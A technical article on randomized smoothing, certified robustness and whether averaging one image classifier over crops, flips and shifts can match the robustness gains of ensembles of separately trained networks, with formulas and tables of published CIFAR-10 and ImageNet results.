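# Patch-based inference as a substitute for ensembles in adversarial robustness

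## What are ensembles, crop-based inference and robustness certificates?

Crop-based inference runs one image classifier on several overlapping crops of a picture, each resized to the dimensions the network expects, and combines the scores into a single prediction. Many papers call the crops patches, hence the name patch-based inference. The practice spread in the early 2010s as a way to gain accuracy with little extra computation. Researchers have since asked whether it can also defend a classifier against deliberate tampering with its input. If so, it could replace the ensemble, a set of separately trained networks with combined outputs, which provides that defense but requires considerable computation.

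### Perturbations, budgets and two measures of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return a wrong class. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Biggio's group and Szegedy's group discovered this weakness independently. An attacker can find such a change with little computation, but small random changes rarely have this effect. Good accuracy on ordinary test images, even noisy ones, is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

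Any claim about robustness assumes a budget, which is a limit on the size of the perturbation. An image can be written as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The attacker adds a second list, the perturbation δ, to it. The L2 size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ size is the largest absolute value of any entry. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

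Published tests tend to use the same few budgets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses all three. The L2 and L∞ budgets are not interchangeable, and a defence that holds in one norm may fail in the other. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget.

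The obvious way to measure robustness is to attack every test image, within the budget, and report the share that the classifier still gets right. This figure is an upper estimate, because a better attack may lower it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, and applied it to 49 models from published defences. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10% in 13 cases and by more than 30% in 8. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, though they also ask for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

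A robustness certificate is a lower bound on robustness. For a given image, it is a computed distance, called the certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the prediction, even one from an attack not yet invented. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least r. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that, for the same classifier and perturbation budget, accuracy under AutoAttack can never fall below certified accuracy, and that the true robust accuracy lies between them. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) states that true robustness often exceeds the certified radius by a factor of two or more. Low certified accuracy may therefore be due to a loose bound as much as to a weak classifier.

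A certificate also doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same for every nearby image. Brau and colleagues stress this, and also that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Heavy augmentation in training can produce a network that is hard to fool but offers no way to prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though the radius it certifies may be tiny.

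### From many networks to many crops

An ensemble in the plainest form runs k networks on the same picture and averages their outputs. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, build theirs from networks of identical architecture that differ only in the random seed used for training. They average the logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities. With f₁, …, fₖ for the networks, the combined score is

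(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x)) / k,

and the class with the highest combined score wins. The price is k training runs, and k sets of weights to store.

Averaging over crops is about as old in deep learning as averaging over networks. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, trace it back to Krizhevsky and colleagues, who took five crops of 224 × 224 pixels from each ImageNet picture, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the network's ten answers. Two years later the GoogLeNet entry to the 2014 ImageNet competition went much further. It resized each picture to four scales, took three squares from each, and from every square took the four corner crops, the centre crop and the whole square shrunk to fit, all of them also mirrored: 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 crops. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper on that entry, breaks down the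 error by number of networks and number of crops. (Top-5 error counts a picture as wrong when the true class is missing from the five highest-scoring ones.)

| Networks | Crops per picture | Network runs per picture | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.07% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.15% |
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 7.89% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 8.09% |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 7.62% |
| 7 | 144 | 1,008 | 6.67% |

One network on 144 crops had a slightly lower error than seven networks on one crop each, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train fewer networks. But in the last row, adding six networks with 144 crops already in use lowered the error by another 1.22 points, so the crops did not provide all the benefit of the extra networks. The ensemble may also have been less varied than it should have been, because all seven networks started from the same initial weights by mistake. These are errors on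 unaltered images, so they don't measure robustness to attacks.

Crops have costs of their own. Shanmugam and colleagues looked at individual predictions under a standard recipe of 30 versions per picture (two flips, five crops, three scales). Accuracy nearly always rose on balance, yet for one common network on ImageNet a little over a third of the changed labels changed to a wrong one. Crops pull the prediction towards small or off-centre objects, so that a palace becomes a dome. They can also cut away the one feature that matters: bougainvilleas suffered because some crops missed the white stamen that sets the flower apart. The practice has survived all the same. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) uses a weighted average over six views, namely the picture, two copies shifted by one pixel, and the mirror images of all three. (A view, more generally, is any version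 of the input given to the network, whether a crop, a flip, a shift, a rescaled copy or the original.)

The proposal that concerns robustness is to swap the k networks for k views. Write v₁, …, vₖ for the operations that produce the views, and f for a single network. The combined score becomes

(f(v₁(x)) + f(v₂(x)) + … + f(vₖ(x))) / k.

Prediction takes k runs whether we use k networks or run one network on k crops, but using one network avoids training k of them, which takes a lot of computation when each needs special training for robustness. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) tests this approach against attacks, using flips and crops. *Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applies it to certificates, on the hypothesis that small affine transformations of a picture, such as shifts and changes of scale, provide enough diversity to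 imitate an ensemble. Diversity matters because averaging helps to the extent that the mistakes differ. Separately trained networks make partly different mistakes on the same picture, but one network run on ten nearly identical crops might make the same mistake on all of them.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Most of the relevant certificates come from randomized smoothing. This method builds a smoothed classifier from a base classifier, which can be any function that takes an image and returns a class. For an image x, the smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier returns most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in x. Others had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it before Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one.

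Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, handles one picture at a time.

1. Make a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run the base classifier on each, and note the class with the most votes. This class is the candidate.
2. Make a large number n of fresh noisy copies (100,000), run the base classifier again, and count the votes for the candidate.
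3. Compute from this count a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true share of the votes. The bound may exceed the true share with a probability of at most α, which they set at 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate together with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the class that led in the first sample probably did so partly by chance. An estimate of its share from the same votes would be too high.

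Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function Φ, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. Φ⁻¹ therefore converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and a bare majority gives a radius of zero. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. With 100,000 samples, the candidate needs roughly 90,300 votes to reach that p, because the bound is slightly below the observed share. If p rises to 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R nearly doubles, to about 1.16.

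A share of votes translates into a distance because moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and two clouds close together overlap so heavily that no base classifier's vote shares can differ much between them. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers that give the winner a share of at least p around x, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. The winner's share under that classifier after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation. This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the winner's share to about 0.75 at worst, and reducing it to one half takes a length of 0.64.

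The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share of the votes. If p is a lower bound on the winner's share and q is an upper bound on the share of every other class, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). CERTIFY sets q = 1 − p, as if all the remaining votes had gone to a single other class, which reduces the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses the loss from this simplification. If a picture's top class gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.58σ, but CERTIFY abstains because the top class has less than half the votes.

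Cohen and colleagues also proved that no radius larger than the R in the full theorem can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation there is some base classifier with the same shares for which the prediction flips. Certifying a larger radius with CERTIFY therefore requires a higher σ or a higher p. Raising σ lowers accuracy, because the noise hides the content of the picture along with the perturbation. On ImageNet, their classifier with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3.0 took σ = 1.00, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%, and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%. Ensembles and crops are attempts to raise p without changing σ.

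Sampling limits R however good the base classifier is. Suppose that all n noisy copies vote for the candidate. If its true share were p, a unanimous vote would have probability pⁿ, so the lowest share compatible with the result at level α is p = α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81. So no picture can be certified at a radius above about 3.81σ, which is about 1.91 at σ = 0.5. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. Sampling is also slow. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one picture took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Using ten networks, or one network on ten crops, would multiply that by about ten, to some 18 minutes for a single ImageNet picture.

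### Summary figures, and what may serve as a base classifier

Papers on smoothing usually report certified accuracy at several radii, and often the abstention rate, which is the share of pictures for which the procedure gives no answer because the votes do not establish a winning class. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. The abstention rate depends on the number of samples as well as on the classifier. Cohen and colleagues also have a routine that needs less computation because it predicts a class without certifying a radius. It abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead of the second; on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a perturbation slightly shorter than the radius R, which cannot change the smoothed classifier's true prediction but can bring the vote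 so close to a tie that the sampling routine often gives no answer.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over the test set, counting wrong predictions as zero. It is a convenient single number, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using it. Their main objection is that Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, so raising the winner's share from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. In their toy example, with two equally common classes and σ = 1, a classifier that always returns the same class has a higher ACR, from 200 samples upwards, than one that gives the right class 90% of the votes on every picture. If averaging over ensembles or crops mostly makes confident votes more nearly unanimous, ACR will rise although hardly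 any new pictures become correct, so certified accuracy at each radius is a safer measure.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, a property of smoothing that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls model-agnostic, or black-box. The base classifier may be one network, the average of fifty networks, or a routine that cuts a picture into crops, runs one network on each and takes the mean or maximum score. In practice, it has to handle noise, so Cohen and colleagues train theirs on noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the network is trained only on clean pictures.

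The only condition is that the noise must be added to the input of the base classifier, and that input must be the same list of numbers x that the attacker perturbs, because R is a distance between such lists. A routine that receives a noisy picture and then crops it meets this condition. If a routine instead crops the clean picture and adds separate noise to each crop, its input is all the crops together rather than x, and the theorem's radius is then a distance between sets of crops.

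## What does an ensemble of separately trained networks gain?

An ensemble can serve as the base classifier without modification, because all k networks receive the same noisy image. At a fixed σ, the ensemble can enlarge the certified radius only by raising p, the winning class's share of the noisy votes. Horváth and colleagues predicted when averaging raises p and by how much, and tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To substitute for an ensemble, crops would have to match their results with a single set of weights.

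### How averaging raises the winner's share

Take one picture, and call the winning class's logit minus a rival's the margin. The margin varies from one noisy copy to the next, and the rival beats the winner wherever the margin falls below zero. Suppose that every network's margin has the same mean m and the same variance s², and that the margins of any two networks have covariance ζs². Here ζ is the correlation between members, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the sum of k margins consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, and averaging divides the total by k²:

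variance of the average margin = (ks² + k(k − 1)ζs²) / k² = s² × (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

The mean stays at m. The factor (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k is 1/25, or 0.04, for 25 uncorrelated networks and 20.2/25, or about 0.81, for 25 networks correlated at 0.8. Adding more networks with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.8, because the factor falls toward ζ as k grows. The first few networks provide most of the benefit. Whatever the value of ζ, three networks remove two-thirds of the variance that an unlimited number would remove, five remove four-fifths and ten remove nine-tenths.

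If the winner has a single rival and its margin is normally distributed, its share of the votes is Φ(m/s). The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is then σm/s, so halving s doubles the radius. With σ = 0.5 and m equal to half of s, one network gives the winner 69% of the votes and a radius of 0.25. Twenty-five uncorrelated networks divide s by five, which raises the share to 99.4% and the radius to 1.25. If the networks are correlated at 0.8, the share rises to only 71% and the radius to 0.28.

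For many classes and any distribution, Horváth and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the share of votes that the winning class loses. That share is at most the sum, over all rival classes, of the margin's variance divided by its squared mean. The bound applies only when the mean margin is positive. If the networks on average prefer a wrong class, averaging concentrates the votes on that class, and the ensemble is wrong more consistently than its members.

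### Variation from training and variation from noise

A network's margin on a noisy picture depends on both the randomness in its training and the noise. Horváth and colleagues therefore split the logits into a clean part, which the network returns for the unaltered picture, and a noise part, which is the change caused by the noise, each with its own ζ. They estimated both values from 50 copies of ResNet20, a small network with about 270,000 parameters, trained from different random seeds on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and tested at σ = 0.25. They found a ζ of about 0 for the clean part and about 0.82 for the noise part. This means that two such networks make practically unrelated errors on the clean picture, but noise shifts their scores in much the same direction. According to the formula, an ensemble of 50 keeps 2% of the variance due to training and 82% of the variance due to noise.

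The split changes how one should read the variance formula, because certification starts from networks that are already trained. Their clean scores are fixed, so only the noise varies from vote to vote, and averaging reduces this variance by less than a fifth. The rest of the benefit comes from the clean margin. An ensemble's margin is close to the average over many training runs, while a single run may produce a much smaller one. A network that happens to have an unusually large margin on a particular picture can even do worse in an ensemble than alone. Crops cannot provide this average over training runs, because a single network comes from a single run.

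The model behind these numbers assumes that the two parts are independent and that noise has no effect on average. On 100 pictures with 1,000 noisy copies each, these assumptions fitted well at σ = 0.25. The fit was looser at σ = 1.0, because networks no longer respond roughly linearly to such strong noise. For one example picture, the model predicts that going from one network to 50 increases the expected radius by 191%, because the extra networks change p itself. Giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies increases the radius by 28%, since extra copies only make the estimate of p more precise.

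### Measured gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main experiment on CIFAR-10 used ten ResNet110 networks, a deeper architecture with 1.7 million parameters, at σ = 0.5. Horváth and colleagues certified 500 test pictures, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. They compared each ensemble with its best member, chosen on a separate set of pictures. The experiment covered three training methods. Gaussian training adds noise to the training pictures, Consistency training also penalises predictions that change from one noisy copy to another, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier.

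| Training | Networks | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
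| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Ensembles gain less when their networks are trained with better methods. An ensemble raises ACR by 21% with Gaussian training, 7% with Consistency and 3% with SmoothAdv, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 5% to 21%. At radius 0.5, the ten SmoothAdv networks together certify one picture fewer than the best single one. A single Consistency network also has a higher ACR than ten Gaussian networks, although the ten certify more pictures at radii up to 0.5. Training the Consistency network took 3.3 hours on one graphics card, while training the ten Gaussian networks took about 17. Training the ten SmoothAdv networks took about 275 hours, and combining them raised ACR by 0.023.

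The larger gains far exceed the variation between random seeds. Horváth and colleagues divided their 50 Gaussian ResNet20 networks into ten ensembles of five. The ensembles' certified accuracy at radius 0.75 averaged 36.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while the individual networks averaged 27.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

Ensemble size had almost exactly the effect that the formula predicts. At σ = 0.25, the ACR of Gaussian ResNet20 ensembles was 0.434 with one member, 0.486 with three, 0.500 with five, 0.510 with ten and 0.517 with 50. Three members thus achieved 63% of the gain from 50, and five achieved 80%. This match is closer than one should expect, since ACR is not proportional to variance. In practice, an ensemble of 50 is hardly better than one of five, and this holds for Consistency training too. Several small networks can also replace a large one. Three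 Gaussian ResNet20 networks had a higher ACR than a single ResNet110, with 47% as many parameters in total.

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, an ensemble of three ResNet50s (25.6 million parameters each) raised ACR from 0.856 for the best member to 0.968 with Gaussian training, and from 1.022 to 1.108 with Consistency training. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose by three and two points respectively. The SmoothAdv ensemble combined three published networks trained against attacks of different strengths. ACR rose from 1.011 to 1.065, but certified accuracy at radius 0 was 38.6%, two points below the best member, because one of the three networks reached only 32.0%.

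Uneven quality also limits ensembles that mix training methods. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a SmoothAdv network and a Consistency network together had an ACR of 0.572, and adding a third network that was weaker on this measure lowered it to 0.567. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) argues for mixing, with an analysis of when members trained by different methods reduce the variance. The two results are compatible because a new member contributes its own average margin as well as its own errors, and a poor margin can outweigh the benefit of added variety.

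### Ten times the computation, and two ways to reduce it

For a fair comparison with an ensemble of ten, the single network needs ten times as many noisy copies. With a million copies, the single Gaussian network on CIFAR-10 reached an ACR of 0.552, far below the ensemble's 0.648. With Consistency training the two were nearly equal, at 0.752 for the single network and 0.756 for the ensemble. But the extra copies helped the single network mainly on pictures where the vote was already almost unanimous. At radius 0.25 it certified 54.8% of pictures, the same as with 100,000 copies, while the ensemble certified 59.0%. The single network did better only at radius 2.0, where it certified 14.6% and the ensemble certified none, because 100,000 copies cannot certify that radius at σ = 0.5. Horváth and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet when they compared an ensemble of three networks with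 one network on three times as many copies.

They also propose two ways to save computation. The first, adaptive sampling, suits a tester who wants to know whether a picture is safe up to one radius fixed in advance:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and count the votes.
2. Stop if the count is high enough to certify the radius, or so low that more copies would almost certainly not help.
3. Otherwise repeat with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000, and abstain if the last stage settles nothing.

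The procedure could certify wrongly by chance at any of its four stages, so each stage gets only a quarter of the permitted error probability α. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000 to compensate for this stricter limit.

The second technique, early stopping on consensus, ranks the members by their accuracy on noisy pictures and runs the best K first. If these K agree on the class, it returns their average and skips the other members. The certificate remains valid because the stopping rule is part of the base classifier. With K = 5 in an ensemble of ten Consistency networks at σ = 0.25, ACR stayed at 0.583 and certification ran 1.6 times as fast. With K = 2, it ran more than three times as fast and kept 81% of the gain over a single network.

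Together, the two techniques made certification of the ten networks between 10 and 67 times as fast, with the smallest speedups at radii that are large relative to σ. At every radius tested, the ensemble needed no more time than one network under the standard procedure. Adaptive sampling also speeds up a single network, by a factor of up to 33, so the ensemble is still slower when both use it. Adaptive sampling only determines whether the chosen radius can be certified, which is not enough to compute ACR. Both techniques would work with k views of a picture in place of k networks, since they don't require separately trained members. They don't reduce the computation needed for training.

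### Why the members' gradients should differ

The variance formula treats ζ as a given. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, trace robustness back to the gradients of the members, that is, to the direction in which a small change of the picture alters each member's margin fastest. They measure margins in confidences between 0 and 1 instead of logits. With equal weights, let m be the average margin over a rival class, g the length of the averaged gradient of that margin, and β a bound on how fast each member's gradients can change from place to place. The ensemble's correct prediction then holds for every perturbation shorter than r if, for each rival class,

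gr + βr² ≤ m.

To a first approximation, a perturbation of length r can lower the margin m by at most gr. The gradient may grow along the way, which can lower the margin by another βr². If m is larger than gr + βr², the rival class can't score higher than the predicted class. Conversely, an ensemble that is robust up to r must satisfy gr ≤ m + βr². The abstract calls diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary", but when gr is between m − βr² and m + βr², the theorem doesn't determine whether the ensemble is robust. This gap closes only for linear members, where β is 0.

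Diversity has its effect through g, because gradients are vectors and can partly cancel when averaged. The average of two gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way, about 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposed. Training could also shorten every member's gradient, but a network that hardly responds to its input classifies poorly. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) had already made a similar argument using linear bounds on each network's output. It adds that equal weights don't guarantee cancellation when there are few networks to choose from, and therefore optimises the weights. Horváth and colleagues, however, gained nothing from learned weights for similar networks trained from different seeds.

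The gradient condition and the variance formula describe the same effect. Where a network is roughly linear, noise shifts its margin by the dot product of the noise and the gradient. For two members with gradients of equal length, the correlation between their noise parts is therefore the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The measured ζ of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, so networks that differ only in their random seed are far from the 90 degrees at which their noise parts would be uncorrelated.

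Yang and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method, diversity-regularized training (DRT), because the theorem certifies very little. In ordinary networks β is very large. Averaging the confidences over Gaussian noise reduces it to at most 2/σ², but the inequality still cannot hold for r above about 0.71σ, since m is at most 1. They therefore certify with the standard procedure instead, and use DRT to make the members' gradients differ more and to increase their margins. DRT adds two penalties, computed on noisy pictures that both members of a pair classify correctly.

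Plain averaging of three ResNet110 networks with Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 13.6% to 15.9%, and DRT raised it to 24.9%. Yang and colleagues describe the gain from plain averaging as usually less than 2%. That matches their ImageNet results, but their gains on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian training were about six points at radii 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, using DRT to make the networks disagree in useful ways lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 58.2% for the plain Gaussian ensemble to 52.2%.

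### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Better single classifiers have since overtaken these ensembles. Most of the progress came from denoised smoothing, in which the base classifier consists of a denoiser followed by a classifier. The strongest denoisers are diffusion models, large generative networks that learn to estimate the noise in a picture. They make it possible to use a classifier trained on clean pictures. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that errors in the noise estimate make the cleaned picture differ from the original, which lowers such a classifier's accuracy. They fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen to increase the classifier's errors, and claimed the best L2 results to date.

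The following table sets their figures beside those of Yang and colleagues, as certified accuracy at several radii.

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, Gaussian training | 47.4% | 23.1% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 19.6% | 12.4% |
| Average of three, Gaussian training | 53.6% | 29.2% | 47.2% | 38.6% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
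| Average of three, SmoothAdv with DRT | 60.2% | 39.5% | 46.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 23.2% |
| One classifier behind a diffusion denoiser (2025) | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

On ImageNet, the single classifier from 2025 is some 20 points ahead of the older ensembles at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Its denoiser and classifier together have about 640 million parameters, against 77 million for three copies of ResNet50, so scale may account for much of the lead. The ImageNet figures are also based on only 100 images, so they are uncertain by about nine points either way. On CIFAR-10 the lead is smaller and depends on the baseline. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a single SmoothAdv network at 63.4% for radius 0.5, slightly above their own result. Yang and colleagues measured 54.4% for the same method, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

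A second line of work lets the noise level σ vary between pictures. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that this is valid as long as σ is constant within the certified radius. One smoothed model selects σ and certifies that the choice is stable, a second classifies with that σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the relative improvement over earlier variable-noise methods was 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, with about 60% more computation at prediction. The first model can also select among several separately trained classifiers, in which case only one runs on each picture and their outputs are not averaged.

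Some recent figures look much higher because they use a different norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 3.0, but it measures that radius in L1, the sum of the absolute changes. A perturbation can be spread over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so an L1 radius of 3.0 covers all L2 perturbations only up to a length of about 0.05.

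The figures for ensembles of ordinary networks don't show how much an ensemble would add to a diffusion-denoised classifier. Gains shrank from Gaussian training to SmoothAdv, which suggests that a strong base classifier would benefit less, but Horváth and colleagues got a sizeable gain from an ensemble of older denoisers. They put four different denoisers in front of one ResNet110 trained on clean images and averaged the four outputs. At σ = 0.25, ACR rose from 0.378 for the best denoiser to 0.445, and certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rose from 19.2% to 29.0%. Only the classifier's input differed, as it would with crops, but the method still required training four denoisers.

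*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) produces varied predictions without further training. Its denoiser takes several random steps, so repeated runs on the same picture give different results, and the classifier can vote on them. On ImageNet, going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. The paper attributes the rise to extra votes increasing the share of the correct class on easy pictures. On a picture that the classifier usually gets wrong, voting reduces that share, for the same reason that averaging makes an ensemble more reliably wrong when its mean margin is negative.

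## How much diversity do crops, flips and small affine transformations provide?

All views of an image pass through the same weights, so the diversity that Joshi and colleagues rely on has to come from the operations that produce the views.

### Views as linear maps

If a picture is written as a list of numbers x, most of the usual views are linear functions of x, so the i-th view is Aᵢx for some matrix Aᵢ. Each row of a flip's matrix contains a single 1, which picks the pixel at the mirrored position. A crop's matrix has the same kind of rows, but fewer of them, because it leaves out the pixels outside the crop. A shift picks a neighbouring pixel and fills the vacated border with zeros. Rescaling and rotation need values between pixels, so their rows hold a few fractional weights. If a crop is then resized, Aᵢ is the product of the two matrices. Some augmentations aren't linear, such as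 stretching the contrast until the darkest pixel is black, which depends on the picture's own values.

Pérez and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of such views under attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, and call the method TTE. They chose flips and padded crops because both only rearrange pixels, so an attacker can still compute gradients through the whole procedure. To make a padded crop of a 32 × 32 picture, they add a four-pixel black border and cut a 32 × 32 square from the result, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. Smooth-Reduce instead enlarges the picture to 36 × 36 and cuts 32 × 32 squares from that, so its crops also magnify the content slightly.

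Views can differ in the pixels they keep. A padded crop shifted by four pixels horizontally and vertically keeps 77% of the picture and is black elsewhere. Two Smooth-Reduce crops at random positions share about 90% of their area on average. Views also differ in how the content lines up with the network's internal grid. A convolutional network typically reduces its resolution several times by evaluating only every second position, so a shift of one pixel changes which positions contribute to the final scores. Rescaling also changes the apparent size of objects.

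Changing the view doesn't change the mistakes the network learned in training. If the network treats a green background as evidence for a frog, it will do so in every crop with a green background.

### The gradient of an average over views

For small perturbations, the diversity that counts is in the gradients. Let m(x) be the network's margin over a rival class. The average margin over k views is the sum of m(Aᵢx) divided by k, and by the chain rule its gradient is

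(A₁ᵀ∇m(A₁x) + … + Aₖᵀ∇m(Aₖx)) / k.

Each ∇m(Aᵢx) has one entry for every pixel of the view. The transposed matrix Aᵢᵀ maps these entries to the pixels of the original image. For a flip, it mirrors the gradient back. For a crop, it puts the entries where the crop came from and zeros everywhere else. For a rescaled view, it distributes each entry over the original pixels that contributed to the corresponding pixel of the view.

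If the k pulled-back gradients all have length g and the cosine between pairs of them averages c, their mean has length g√((1 + c(k − 1))/k). The fraction under the root is the factor from the variance formula for ensembles, with c in place of ζ. The same factor appears because the cosine again equals the correlation between responses to noise, provided the noise is added before cropping. With ten views, the mean gradient is 68% shorter than a single one at c = 0 but only 9% shorter at c = 0.8. For L∞ attacks, the relevant measure of size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which cancellation reduces in the same way.

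Suppose a network scored every picture x the same as its mirror image Ax. Then m(Ax) = m(x) for all x, and differentiating both sides gives Aᵀ∇m(Ax) = ∇m(x). The two pulled-back gradients would be identical, and averaging them would gain nothing. Views can add diversity only where the network is not invariant to the transformation.

But a view that changes the scores a lot may do so because the network performs poorly on it, which lowers the average margin. The distance to the decision boundary is roughly the margin divided by the gradient's length, so adding a view helps only if it shortens the mean gradient by a larger fraction than it lowers the mean margin. For the original picture plus one view, with gradients of equal length, the mean gradient is 5% shorter if c = 0.8, and the benefit disappears once the view's margin is about 10% below the original's. If c = 0.5, the benefit disappears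 once the view's margin is about 27% below.

### Which flips and crops help under attack

Pérez and colleagues took published networks that already had some robustness and averaged each network's scores over the original picture and a fixed set of views. For CIFAR-10, the network was trained with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output under attack. For ImageNet, it was Feature Denoising, an adversarially trained network with layers that filter its internal features. Without extra views, the CIFAR-10 network classified 53.11% of attacked pictures correctly and the ImageNet network 50.20%. The table below shows the gains over those figures in percentage points.

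| Views added to the original picture | CIFAR-10, TRADES | ImageNet, Feature Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 1.70 | 0.97 |
| 1 crop | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| 2 crops | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 3 crops | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 4 crops | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Flip, 1 crop | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| Flip, 2 crops | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Flip, 3 crops | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| Flip, 4 crops | 1.32 | 1.23 |
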